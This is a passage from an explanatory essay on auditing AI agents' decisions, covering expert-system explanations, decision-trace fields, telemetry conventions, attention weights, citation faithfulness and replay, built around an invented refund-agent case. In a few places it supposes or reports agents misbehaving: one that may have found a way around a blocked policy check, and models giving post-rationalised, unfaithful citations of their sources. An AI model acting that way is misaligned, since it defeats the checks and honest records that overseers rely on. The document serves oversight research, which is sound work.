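To store the missing knowledge explicitly, Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept its diagnostic strategy in separate rules that it could explain. Working out what MYCIN's rules had been for took many hours of consultation with their original authors.

Deciding where a justification should stop is harder. The explanation of the tetracycline rule can go from teeth to bone deposits to chemical bonding, and each step raises a further question. Clancey argued that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already understand. Most readers will accept that a drug blackens children's teeth without asking why blackened teeth are bad. The amount of justification needed therefore depends on who is asking and what they already know, so a developer cannot set it once for everyone.

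Clancey (1993) became more cautious about what such justifications prove. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls that in the 1970s the researchers thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now calls them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret why someone wrote a rule and improve it later. That seems right, so a justification needs checking just as a trace does.

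### Recording the reasons for the design

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in amounts only slightly too large. Its early explanations were English versions of its code and execution trace. When a user asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, the explanation was that the main goal was to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that the program was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This did not explain what calcium had to do with digitalis, so it would not help a doctor who did not already know.

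Swartout (1983) set out to fix this in *XPLAIN*. He compared an expert system to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had used the medical reasons to write the advisor, but the program ran without them, so nobody had put them in. Swartout had another program write the advisor and record the reasons as it did so.

XPLAIN started with two kinds of knowledge, a domain model and domain principles. The domain model held facts about causes. For example, high calcium and too much digitalis both make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles were general methods, such as reducing a drug's dose if the patient has a condition that contributes to the same dangerous effect as the drug.

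XPLAIN searched the model for conditions that fitted this principle and found high calcium, low potassium and damaged heart muscle. It then wrote code to check for each one. It stored each match, and the goals from which it had derived each step, in what Swartout called a refinement structure. When a doctor asked why the finished advisor needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could look up the match and explain how low potassium makes digitalis more dangerous.

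The refinement structure is also a trace, but it records how XPLAIN wrote the program, because that is when the reasons were used. XPLAIN could separately record what the finished advisor did for a particular patient. When programmers write explanations by hand, someone can change the code and forget to change the text. XPLAIN avoided this problem by producing the code and its explanations from the same material.

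The work also exposed a medical mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Its explanation of one case correctly reports that the user said myxedema was present and that the program set a reduction factor of 0.67. When Swartout tried to represent this in XPLAIN, myxedema failed a requirement that its effects add to those of the other sensitivities. The medical literature showed that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up. Myxedema therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body. The old trace accurately recorded the mistaken step, and Swartout found the mistake only when he had to give a reason for that step.

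XPLAIN rewrote major parts of the advisor, but not all of it. It could explain why it reduced a dose better than why it chose a particular amount, because the developer supplied the numerical constants. Swartout also acknowledged that XPLAIN could not explain its tests for whether a method was suitable, such as whether the effects of two conditions add up, although these tests involved medical judgments. Its justifications also depended on the accuracy of the domain model. If the model had contained a false causal link, XPLAIN would presumably have produced a coherent explanation of a bad recommendation.

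### Separating the explanation from the reasoning

Swartout thought it would sometimes help to tell users "white lies", as teachers do when they introduce a simplified version of a theory. He suggested that XPLAIN could keep older, simpler versions of a program and explain those before describing what the current version did. Michael Wick and William Thompson went further and questioned whether an explanation had to follow the program's reasoning.

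Wick and Thompson (1992) argue in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, so they suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. Their earlier paper, *Reconstructive Explanation*, had proposed treating explanation as a problem in its own right and said that explanation often requires reorganising the reasoning and adding more knowledge of the subject. In their approach, after the expert system reaches a conclusion, a separate process builds a route to it from the evidence. Kühn and Birk (1993) applied this approach to manufacturing in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*.

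Wick (1994) distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which a separate process constructs. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, he describes the line of explanation as made of "plausible connections" between elements of the line of reasoning. If the system's method is too complicated for a user, the explanation can present a simpler one instead. Wick defends this by comparing it to what human experts do. They do not remember every step of their thinking, and they fill the gaps with textbook knowledge when asked to explain it. He suggests that this freedom may be part of what makes human explanations good.

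This approach is reasonable for a doctor deciding whether to accept a recommendation. The doctor needs to know whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, and a clear argument from the evidence can show that even if the program reached the diagnosis in a different way. Wick adds that trying to construct such an argument may reveal exceptions to rules that a system has learned from experience, much as people notice flaws in their own ideas while explaining them to a colleague.

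A reconstructed explanation is a poor substitute for a trace if the complaint is about how the system behaved. Southwick warns that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it, and a reconstruction can easily do this. In the invented refund case, a separate process could argue from the policy and the order record that no refund was due because no fault was on record, even though the agent had never looked for a fault report. An auditor could discover the discrepancy only if the shop had also kept the trace and labelled the argument as a reconstruction.

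## What must a decision trace contain?

MYCIN's developers had little trouble deciding what to save, because the program did only a few kinds of things, such as setting goals, trying rules and asking questions. An agent's developers have far more to choose from, including the text of every model call, the result of every tool call and the contents of the databases behind the tools. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work out what evidence each part of that verdict needs.

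### The parts of a verdict

They write the verdict as

$$V=(s,\;c,\;\nu,\;r,\;\sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it took place, $\nu$ is the finding (comply or violate), $r$ is the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from tampering. Each part depends on one of their five dimensions of auditability.

Reconstructing an action depends on *action recoverability*, which Nian and colleagues measure in two ways: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the share of necessary fields that survive for those actions. They use the second measure because a log can list every action and still be useless, for example if it shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer. Suppose that reconstructing a lookup in the invented refund case requires the tool's name, the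 arguments, the result and the version of the stored item. A log that had a line for each of the two lookups but kept only the tool's name would score 2/2 on the first measure and 1/4 on the second.

The context depends on *lifecycle coverage*, which means recording phases of a run such as retries, approvals and handovers. Nian and colleagues again use the example of their office agent, which read customer records and sent an email. Suppose a policy check blocked the first email, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who had only a record of the query and the sent email could not tell whether the agent had followed the policy or found a way around it.

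The finding depends on *policy checkability*, meaning that the record has the fields needed to check a rule. Assigning responsibility depends on *responsibility attribution*, which means recovering the chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task. If one agent delegates to a second, and the second uses an outside service that returns sensitive data, a log of only the second agent's call breaks the chain. Even a complete chain can leave out the person responsible. In the invented refund case, that person is most likely the developer who wrote the agent's instructions without telling it to look up customer notes. The developer took no part in the run, so an auditor would identify them through the version of the instructions.

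The last dimension, *evidence integrity*, ranges from no protection to digital signatures. The other four are of little use if someone could have edited the record unnoticed.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its record reaches a minimum score on each dimension, but they give no guidance on how high the minimums should be and have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Their coverage scores are also hard to use after a complaint. Calculating the share of actions that a log covers requires an independent list of the actions that happened. A developer can make that list during a test, but an auditor who has only the log cannot. Even with the list, the unread note would not lower the score, because the score counts only actions that happened and the agent never read the note.

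### How one missing field can block a verdict

Nian and colleagues state the requirement for policy checkability as a proposition. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that a rule $\pi$ needs, $S_\pi$ the steps whose records could supply them, and $\hat F(s)$ the fields that survive for step $s$. An auditor can decide the rule only if

$$F_\pi\subseteq\bigcup_{s\in S_\pi}\hat F(s)$$

If a necessary field is missing from all of those steps, the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. That is the whole proof, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not a deep result". The condition doesn't depend on the number of events, so the refund rule stays undecidable for the 34-day order however many lookups the invented shop logs. Later analysis can't supply the missing field unless the information left some trace elsewhere.

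A log can meet the condition and still not provide an answer, since its fault field might belong to a different item in the same order. The condition can also be too strict for an individual case. For example, a 20-day order qualifies for a refund whether or not the item is faulty. Developers should therefore design the record for the hardest case a rule covers, and auditors should check which fields matter to the case they are reviewing.

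Sometimes the easiest remedy is to add a rule about procedure. Suppose the invented shop required its agent to read the customer's notes before refusing any claim between 31 and 45 days old. The trace records the order's age but no reading of the notes, so an auditor could find a violation without knowing whether the item was faulty. This would not settle whether the customer was entitled to a refund.

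The finding would also rest on the assumption that if the agent had read the notes, the log would show it. Nian and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity for phases of a run, where a gap can mean either that a phase never happened or that it wasn't recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

All of this applies to what they call structural policies, which a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. They leave open how to check rules whose application depends on meaning and circumstances, such as a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer.

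### The refund agent's record, field by field

A fuller record of the invented refusal might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | Question an auditor could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Model 2.1, refund instructions version 7 | Has the shop already replaced the version that made the mistake? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed | How large a part could chance have played? |
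| Full context | Complete text of all three model calls | Did the model receive the 45-day clause? |
| Memory reads | Order record, revision 3; refund policy, version 12 | Did the agent look for a fault report, and which policy did it apply? |
| Tool arguments and results | Order number and policy query, with the replies | Did the agent look up the right order? |
| Retries and blocked attempts | None | Did the agent first try to pay a refund that another program blocked? |
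| Options considered | None generated | Did the agent evaluate a handover to a human? |
| Approvals | None required | Did anyone approve the refusal, and what could they see? |
| Outcome | Refusal sent, no payment made | What actually happened to the customer and the money? |

An auditor needs both the tool result and the context because they can differ. For instance, the policy store may return both clauses, but the agent's software may cut the 45-day clause before passing the reply to the model. Memory reads need their own field because the software can also insert stored items into the context without any tool call.

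The sampling settings control how the software picks tokens. Temperature sets how readily it picks less probable ones, and a seed is a number that makes its random choices easier to repeat. If the trace omits these settings, the shop could mistake a chance difference between two runs for the effect of a change in the model or the instructions.

Three entries in the table record that nothing happened. An auditor can rely on "none" only if the software writes it after checking, because a blank might mean that the software never records retries or approvals. The approval field should identify the text that the approver saw. A manager who saw only "34 days old, refuse?" would have approved the refusal without seeing the 45-day clause.

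### Should the record include what the agent considered?

Nian and colleagues would require less than this table lists. Their necessary record consists of policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. An option the agent considered and dropped would count only if it had taken the form of such an action.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) asks for more. The document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles. It asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, as well as how the agent divided its goal into parts, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

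For the invented complaint, the narrower record would be enough to show what the agent read and whether it followed a rule about checking notes, but it would be less useful to the developer who has to fix the agent. If the agent had divided its task into "find the order's age" and "reply to the customer", a record of that division would show that it had already left out the question of a fault before its first lookup.

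The narrower record is also insufficient for some rules. Suppose the shop let its agent read a customer's past complaints but forbade it to hold them against the customer. A list of actions would show that the agent had read the complaints, but not whether they had affected the refusal. Nian and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting their framework to structural policies. This makes their position easier to defend but leaves out rules that customers may care about a great deal.

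Software can't observe everything on the Singapore list. Some agents write a task list into their context, so any log of the full context includes it. Rejected plans exist as separate items only if the agent generated more than one plan. The influence of retrieved information is harder to record. The software can log that the policy text entered the context before the refusal, but not how the text affected the refusal, because that happened through the network's arithmetic. To fill in a field called "influence", a developer would have to ask the model or apply an attribution method, and either could produce an unfaithful account. If the field were compulsory, every decision would come with a plausible entry, which could mislead an auditor more than a blank would.

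The companion report's examples set a lower standard than its guidance. It describes Google's approach as logging intermediate reasoning steps "where feasible". It also repeats Google's warning that attackers can target the logs because they may contain sensitive inputs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, and haven't worked out how to reconcile the two.

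A shop in this position would do best to always record actions and the full context. It could also record plans and rejected options where its software handles them as separate items, and label any claim about what influenced a decision as an estimate. The full context is worth the extra storage and privacy risk because it lets an auditor test such a claim later by removing the past complaints and rerunning the decision.

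### What agent software records now

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, already defines names for most of these fields. It maintains common formats for the data that engineers use to monitor software. It represents each operation as a span, which has a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. Its conventions for generative AI specify which attributes describe a model call or a tool call.

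These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them into a repository of their own in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. The older list of attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* covers the refund record unevenly:

| Field | Attributes in the older list | Gap |
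|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Model requested, model that answered, agent version, prompt name | No separate prompt version |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and several others | A seed makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it |
| Full context | Instructions and messages | Software may filter or shorten them |
| Memory reads | Retrieved documents | Minimum entry is an identifier and a relevance score, with no version |
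| Tool arguments and results | Both | A result only if the call succeeded |
| Retries and blocked attempts | None specific to them | Engineers have to work them out from errors and repeated calls |
| Options considered | Number of candidate replies requested, and each reply returned | No mark on the reply that the agent used |
| Approvals | None | The whole field |
| Outcome | Final message and the reason the model stopped | Effects outside the model, such as a payment, need other records |

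The relevance score measures how well a document matched a search. A document with a high score may have had no effect on the answer, so the score could easily mislead someone looking for evidence of influence. The attribute for candidate replies is useful because if an application requests three replies and sends one to the customer, a full log of the model's output contains the two rejected alternatives.

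Much of this information is missing unless someone chooses to record it. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* required only two attributes for every run of an agent, the type of operation and the model's provider. Others, including the model's name, were required when available. Instructions and input messages were opt-in. From the default attributes, the invented shop might learn which model its agent had used and how many tokens it had processed, but not whether the 45-day clause had been in its context. This default is sensible for engineers who want to monitor speed and cost without copying customers' private messages, but it omits the field most important to an auditor.

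The newer conventions come closer to a decision trace. Wang lists operations for planning and memory, and documentation from the software vendor Latitude describes attributes for a memory search's query and for the identifiers and contents of stored records. Wang warns that these spans do not reveal a model's private reasoning and appear only if the agent's software produces them.

Adding that support takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which describes an attempt to have AI agents do much of the work. Some providers now supply traces themselves. Anthropic, for example, added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*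 (2026).

### Recording how the steps connect

A list of spans puts the steps in order, but an auditor also needs to know which information each step used. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a general standard for recording this, PROV, in 2013. PROV describes the history of a piece of data using entities (such as a document), activities, and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). In the invented refund case, the refusal would be an entity generated by an activity that used the order record and the policy text.

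PROV has separate relations for "used" and "derived from", so a developer can record that the final step used the policy text without claiming that the refusal derived from it. But PROV is a general vocabulary with no ready-made fields for things like temperature or prompt version. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) also notes that this kind of graph has no link between steps that ran in sequence but exchanged nothing. The two lookups in the refund case would be unconnected, so an auditor would need timestamps to put them in order.

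Zhao, who is also a co-author of *Auditable Agents*, proposes a graph with two layers. The execution layer shows which agent acted and in what order, which software can read directly from a trace. The dependency layer shows what each step relied on, and every link in it has one of three grades:

- *Observed* means that the trace shows the access, such as an agent editing a named file.
- *Declared* means that a developer added logging to capture reads and writes that the original trace omitted.
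- *Inferred* means that the link rests on a stated assumption. The weakest such assumption is that each step used every earlier step.

Even an observed link shows only that two steps had access to the same resource. In one collection of database tasks, the traces did not show which earlier read an agent relied on when it changed a record, so Zhao linked each important change to every earlier read. The same method would link the invented refusal to both the order and the policy, even if one of them had no effect on the model's answer.

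Zhao tested whether the dependency layer helps predict which runs fail, using six collections of runs from database, programming and web tasks. The baseline was a simple model that used only the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Adding four summary measures of the dependency layer improved predictions on three collections, by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions did not improve on the other three.

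Zhao then replaced the real links with false ones, giving each step the same number of links but to different earlier steps. Zhao had predicted that the real links would do better, but they did not. The average difference across the six collections was −0.0003, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The test gave no evidence that any improvement the layer made to the predictions came from linking each step to the right predecessor.

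The result is narrow, as Zhao points out. Two of the four summary measures depend only on how many links each step has, so the counterfeits could not change them. All the links in the test were of the observed grade, and nobody has yet tested a graph that mixes grades. Predicting failures across hundreds of runs also differs from examining one refusal, where a link to the wrong version of the policy could mislead an auditor.

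The grades could still solve part of the problem with the Singapore list. The invented shop could log the policy text's influence on the refusal as an inferred link and state the assumption behind it, so an auditor would not mistake the estimate for something the software had observed.

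## Does a log of what the system read show what influenced it?

An auditor may need to know whether a stored item was available when the system made its decision, whether the item's text entered the context, and whether it changed the outcome. A memory-access log can show the first two, but not the third.

In the invented refund case, suppose the log also covers writes to the customer records. It shows that someone stored the fault note on day 12, which was 22 days before the refusal, and that the agent read only the order record and the policy. The note was therefore available but unread. If the log is complete, the note's text cannot have affected the refusal, though the agent might have refused even if it had read the note.

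The agent did read the policy, but the log would look the same if a line in its instructions had caused the refusal instead.

A log can establish what the model read only if it follows each item all the way to the model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes research software called TRACE that does this. For each stored memory, TRACE records when the agent's software selected it, how the software turned it into text and when that text entered the context. It also keeps the full request sent to the model's provider.

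### Influences that leave no read event

A language model also relies on what it learned in training, which a log of reads cannot include. The agent's software can log a read because it has to fetch the item from somewhere, but it doesn't fetch individual facts from the model's weights. The weights are used to compute every token, and what the model learned about refunds has no separate entry with a name, version or access time. Many shops have a 30-day refund limit, so a model might refuse a refund on a 34-day-old order because it learned that limit in training, without having read this shop's policy.

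*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a study in which a model reading company earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge did not help, although models trained only on earlier text did better. A log of the documents the model had read would have shown nothing from after 2019.

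An item can also keep influencing an agent after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, study agents that save rules drawn from their own past runs. If an agent follows a bad rule, the records of those runs contain the resulting mistakes, and the agent can infer the rule again from these records after someone deletes it. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but do not prove it.

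Suppose the invented shop's agent once saved the rule "refuse everything after 30 days". A developer deleted the rule, but the agent still consults its old refusals as examples. The log would correctly show that the agent did not read the rule, yet the rule could still be influencing decisions through those examples. To discover this, an auditor would need to know which rules the agent was using when it made the old refusals. Ren and colleagues found no trading-agent design that recorded which later decisions relied on which stored belief.

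### Attention weights

Inside a network, the nearest equivalent to a log of reads is a set of numbers called attention weights. A network has to combine information from different positions in a text. An attention mechanism gives each position $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average

$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the list of numbers that the network has computed for position $t$. It is tempting to treat the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the output. If the words "30 days" had a weight of 0.6 and the clause about faulty items had 0.02, an auditor might conclude that the model had ignored the clause.

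Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested this interpretation on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word after another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement.

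Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". The alternative weights emphasised "was", and the network still gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is the most negative. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the same output.

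Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlation but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set these separately for each review instead of training a model to produce them, and the rest of the network had learned to work with the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide an explanation even if it wasn't the only one.

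They therefore trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed words one at a time. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights. The original weights evidently contained useful information about the words. On a medical dataset about anaemia, however, the new weights did just as well as the originals.

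The dispute has continued. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention as an explanation for transformers, the design behind today's language models. But they find a causal role for what they call efficient attention, which they have to compute from the raw weights.

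An auditor should be careful with attention weights, because each weight belongs to a position, and the numbers at that position may already include information from other words. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed much more closely with other measures of importance in simple networks that did not mix words in this way. A high weight on "30 days" would be a reason to change those words and see what happened, but it would not establish that they caused the refusal.

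### Citations

Some systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) cite their sources. Software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context, and the model writes an answer that cites them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

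For example, a model may answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The document supports the answer, so checking the citation won't reveal that the answer came from training. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Some systems do it by design, because they write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards.

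Wallat and colleagues tested for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give sourced answers. They took a short phrase from a cited answer, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. If the model then cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign that it was merely matching words. Among the runs in which the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the researchers had chosen that document at random, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant document that the first answer had not cited.

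Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control in which they did not plant the phrase. For passages that the first answer had already cited for some other statement, the control showed that planting did not make citation more likely. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected them for having been cited, and 79% to 90% of the time after planting.

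Their main measure used passages that the first answer had not cited. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Three models trained further to find correct answers did not cite more faithfully than the model they were built on.

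Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but I think this goes too far. The model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time, and the test shows only that its citation was easy to change. They acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage did contain the words. The results still show that an answer can stay the same while its citation changes, which makes a citation weak evidence of where the answer came from.

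If the invented agent's refusal had cited the refund policy, the log could confirm that the policy was in the context. To find out whether the 30-day limit came from the policy, an auditor would have to change the policy and see whether the answer changed.

### Replaying a decision with one item altered

Replay makes this kind of test possible. The auditor restores the logged context and runs the model on it many times, then changes one item and runs the model the same number of times again. Researchers test a model's written reasoning similarly, by replacing it with different text.

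For the invented refusal, 100 runs of the final model call under each condition might give these results, which are also invented:

| Context given to the model | Refused | Handed to a human | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Fault note added | 21 | 66 | 13 |
| Unrelated note added | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Policy limit changed from 30 days to 40 | 8 | 3 | 89 |

Adding the fault note cuts refusals from 94 to 21. A note of similar length about where to leave parcels makes almost no difference, so the content of the fault note must matter. Changing the limit to 40 days nearly eliminates refusals, which shows that the model uses the policy text and not just a limit it learned in training.

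The counts also help explain the refusal the customer is complaining about. Since the agent refuses 21 times in 100 with the note, at most 21 of the 94 refusals without it would still have been refusals if the agent had read it. At least 73 of the 94 (78%) would have become a handover or a refund. If the counts are close to the true rates and the original run was typical, this customer was probably refused because the note was missing.

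Altering one item at a time can miss an influence. If the agent's instructions also stated the 30-day limit, deleting it from only the policy or only the instructions might leave the refusals unchanged. The auditor would have to delete it from both to see the effect.

The replay's starting point also affects what it can show. Replaying the final model call with the note added shows whether reading it would have changed the answer. Replaying from the customer's first message shows how often the agent looks for the note, but the tools then need data to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes live reruns, in which the data may have changed, from controlled replays against frozen data. Saved replies are not enough for a controlled replay, because the agent may make a request it did not make the first time. The shop would need a copy of the customer's records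 as they stood on day 34, before the complaint added to them. It would also need a simulated payment tool, or the replays might send real refunds.

Hagar used controlled comparisons like these to study the effect of user memories, which are facts that an agent keeps about a user between conversations. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. The agent had either no memory of the user or one short memory, such as a sentence about a publisher the user liked to read. There were 3,000 runs, and each run with a memory had a matching run without one.

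When a memory named a publisher, that publisher's chance of being among the first three sources cited rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. The two memories would look alike in a memory-access log, because the software inserted each one once into every request. The citations would not have revealed the influence either, because they pointed to articles and not to the memory that helped select them.

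The same memory could also affect models differently. One memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory from 24% to 54%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article, with or without the memory. An auditor who replays a decision on a different model may therefore misjudge what influenced the original decision.

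### Why a decision may not repeat

Even an unaltered replay may not give the original result. The most familiar reason is sampling. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, because the software then always chooses the most probable token.

In practice, a model can still produce different text from the same prompt at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other 8 with "New York City".

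The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example,

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

because the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. A common explanation is that the many cores of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this is not the main cause, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce exactly the same results. But servers process requests from different users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds the numbers. The output can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the shop's log would not show.

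Thinking Machines fixed this by making the order of addition independent of the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. The fix made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. A shop that runs its own model could accept the delay, but one that rents a model depends on what the provider offers.

Running a decision many times averages out this sort of variation, but it does not help if the model has changed. Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update the models they host without notice, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is using. Hagar's software records the model name it requests and the name the provider reports, which would reveal some of these changes.

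Ren and colleagues found that only a few studies of trading agents had replayed decisions on identical inputs. In one they cite, by Khatchadourian, small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, while the leading models were 50% to 96% repeatable. Repeatability doesn't guarantee a good decision, since an agent that never reads customer notes could refuse the same refund every time.

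The revised version of Khatchadourian's study, which covers 2,957 runs, shows that how consistent an agent appears depends heavily on what the auditor compares. In one set of data-handling tasks, an agent reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) found a similar gap with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each run three times on every case. On average, 94% to 95% of runs reached the most common decision for the case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, with the same inputs and results. With three runs, the lowest possible value for either figure is 33%.

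In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. In one run, it worded a search differently and found no earlier cases. In the other two, the search found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation to a human. The agent escalated all three times, so the record may have made no difference, though three runs are too few to be sure. An auditor who saw only one of the runs that found the record might have concluded that the agent was following precedent.

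Ren and colleagues want firms to record the model version and configuration to help auditors explain why a replay gave a different decision. This is one of five elements they consider necessary to reconstruct a trade. The others are time-stamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, the link between the order and its intent, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded more than three.

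A change of model can be particularly hard to notice when there is only one original run. If the invented agent refuses 94 times in 100 replays, the shop cannot tell whether the refusal rate was the same on the day of the complaint or an update has since raised it from 50 in 100. Replaying a fixed set of old decisions every week would give the shop a record of such changes before anyone complained.

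## Can a system record the options it rejected?

Replaying a decision shows what an agent would do with different information, but someone with a complaint usually wants to know why the system did this instead of something else. In the invented refund case, the customer may accept that the agent could not approve the refund and still ask why it didn't pass the claim to a human. Answering that question requires a record of the other options, if there were any.

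### Why auditors want the alternatives

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. One of the main findings was that "Why P?" nearly always means "Why P rather than Q?" P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. People often leave the foil unstated, although the right answer depends on it. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

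The same is true of the invented refusal. Under the 30-day limit, "The order was 34 days old" is a reason to refuse the claim rather than give a refund. It doesn't explain why the system refused the claim instead of handing it to a human, since somebody needs to check claims between 31 and 45 days old for a fault.

Contrastive questions can be easier to answer than plain ones. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, not every feature of a beetle. But the answer requires some information about the foil, the alternative that did not happen. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton, who says the answer should name a cause of the outcome that had no counterpart in the case of the foil. If the agent had drafted a handover and dropped it because no staff were on duty, the lack of staff would be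 the difference the customer was asking about. If it never generated a handover, the auditor has to look for the difference earlier, probably in the agent's instructions.

Some philosophers do not think every why-question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think some questions ask for the whole causal chain leading to an event. An auditor tracing how a payment reached the wrong account may need that chain, and an ordinary execution trace would then help more than a list of alternatives.

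An auditor can easily mistake an option that a system never considered for one that it rejected. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted the solution to a task where an agent would come across it. Many agents displayed the solution but did not use it. In more than 96% of such cases on a software repair benchmark, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. A language model that classified the runs found none in which an agent had deliberately rejected the solution as suspicious. Someone who saw only that the solution was in the context but not in the final work could easily have assumed that the agent had rejected it.

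### Systems that score their candidates

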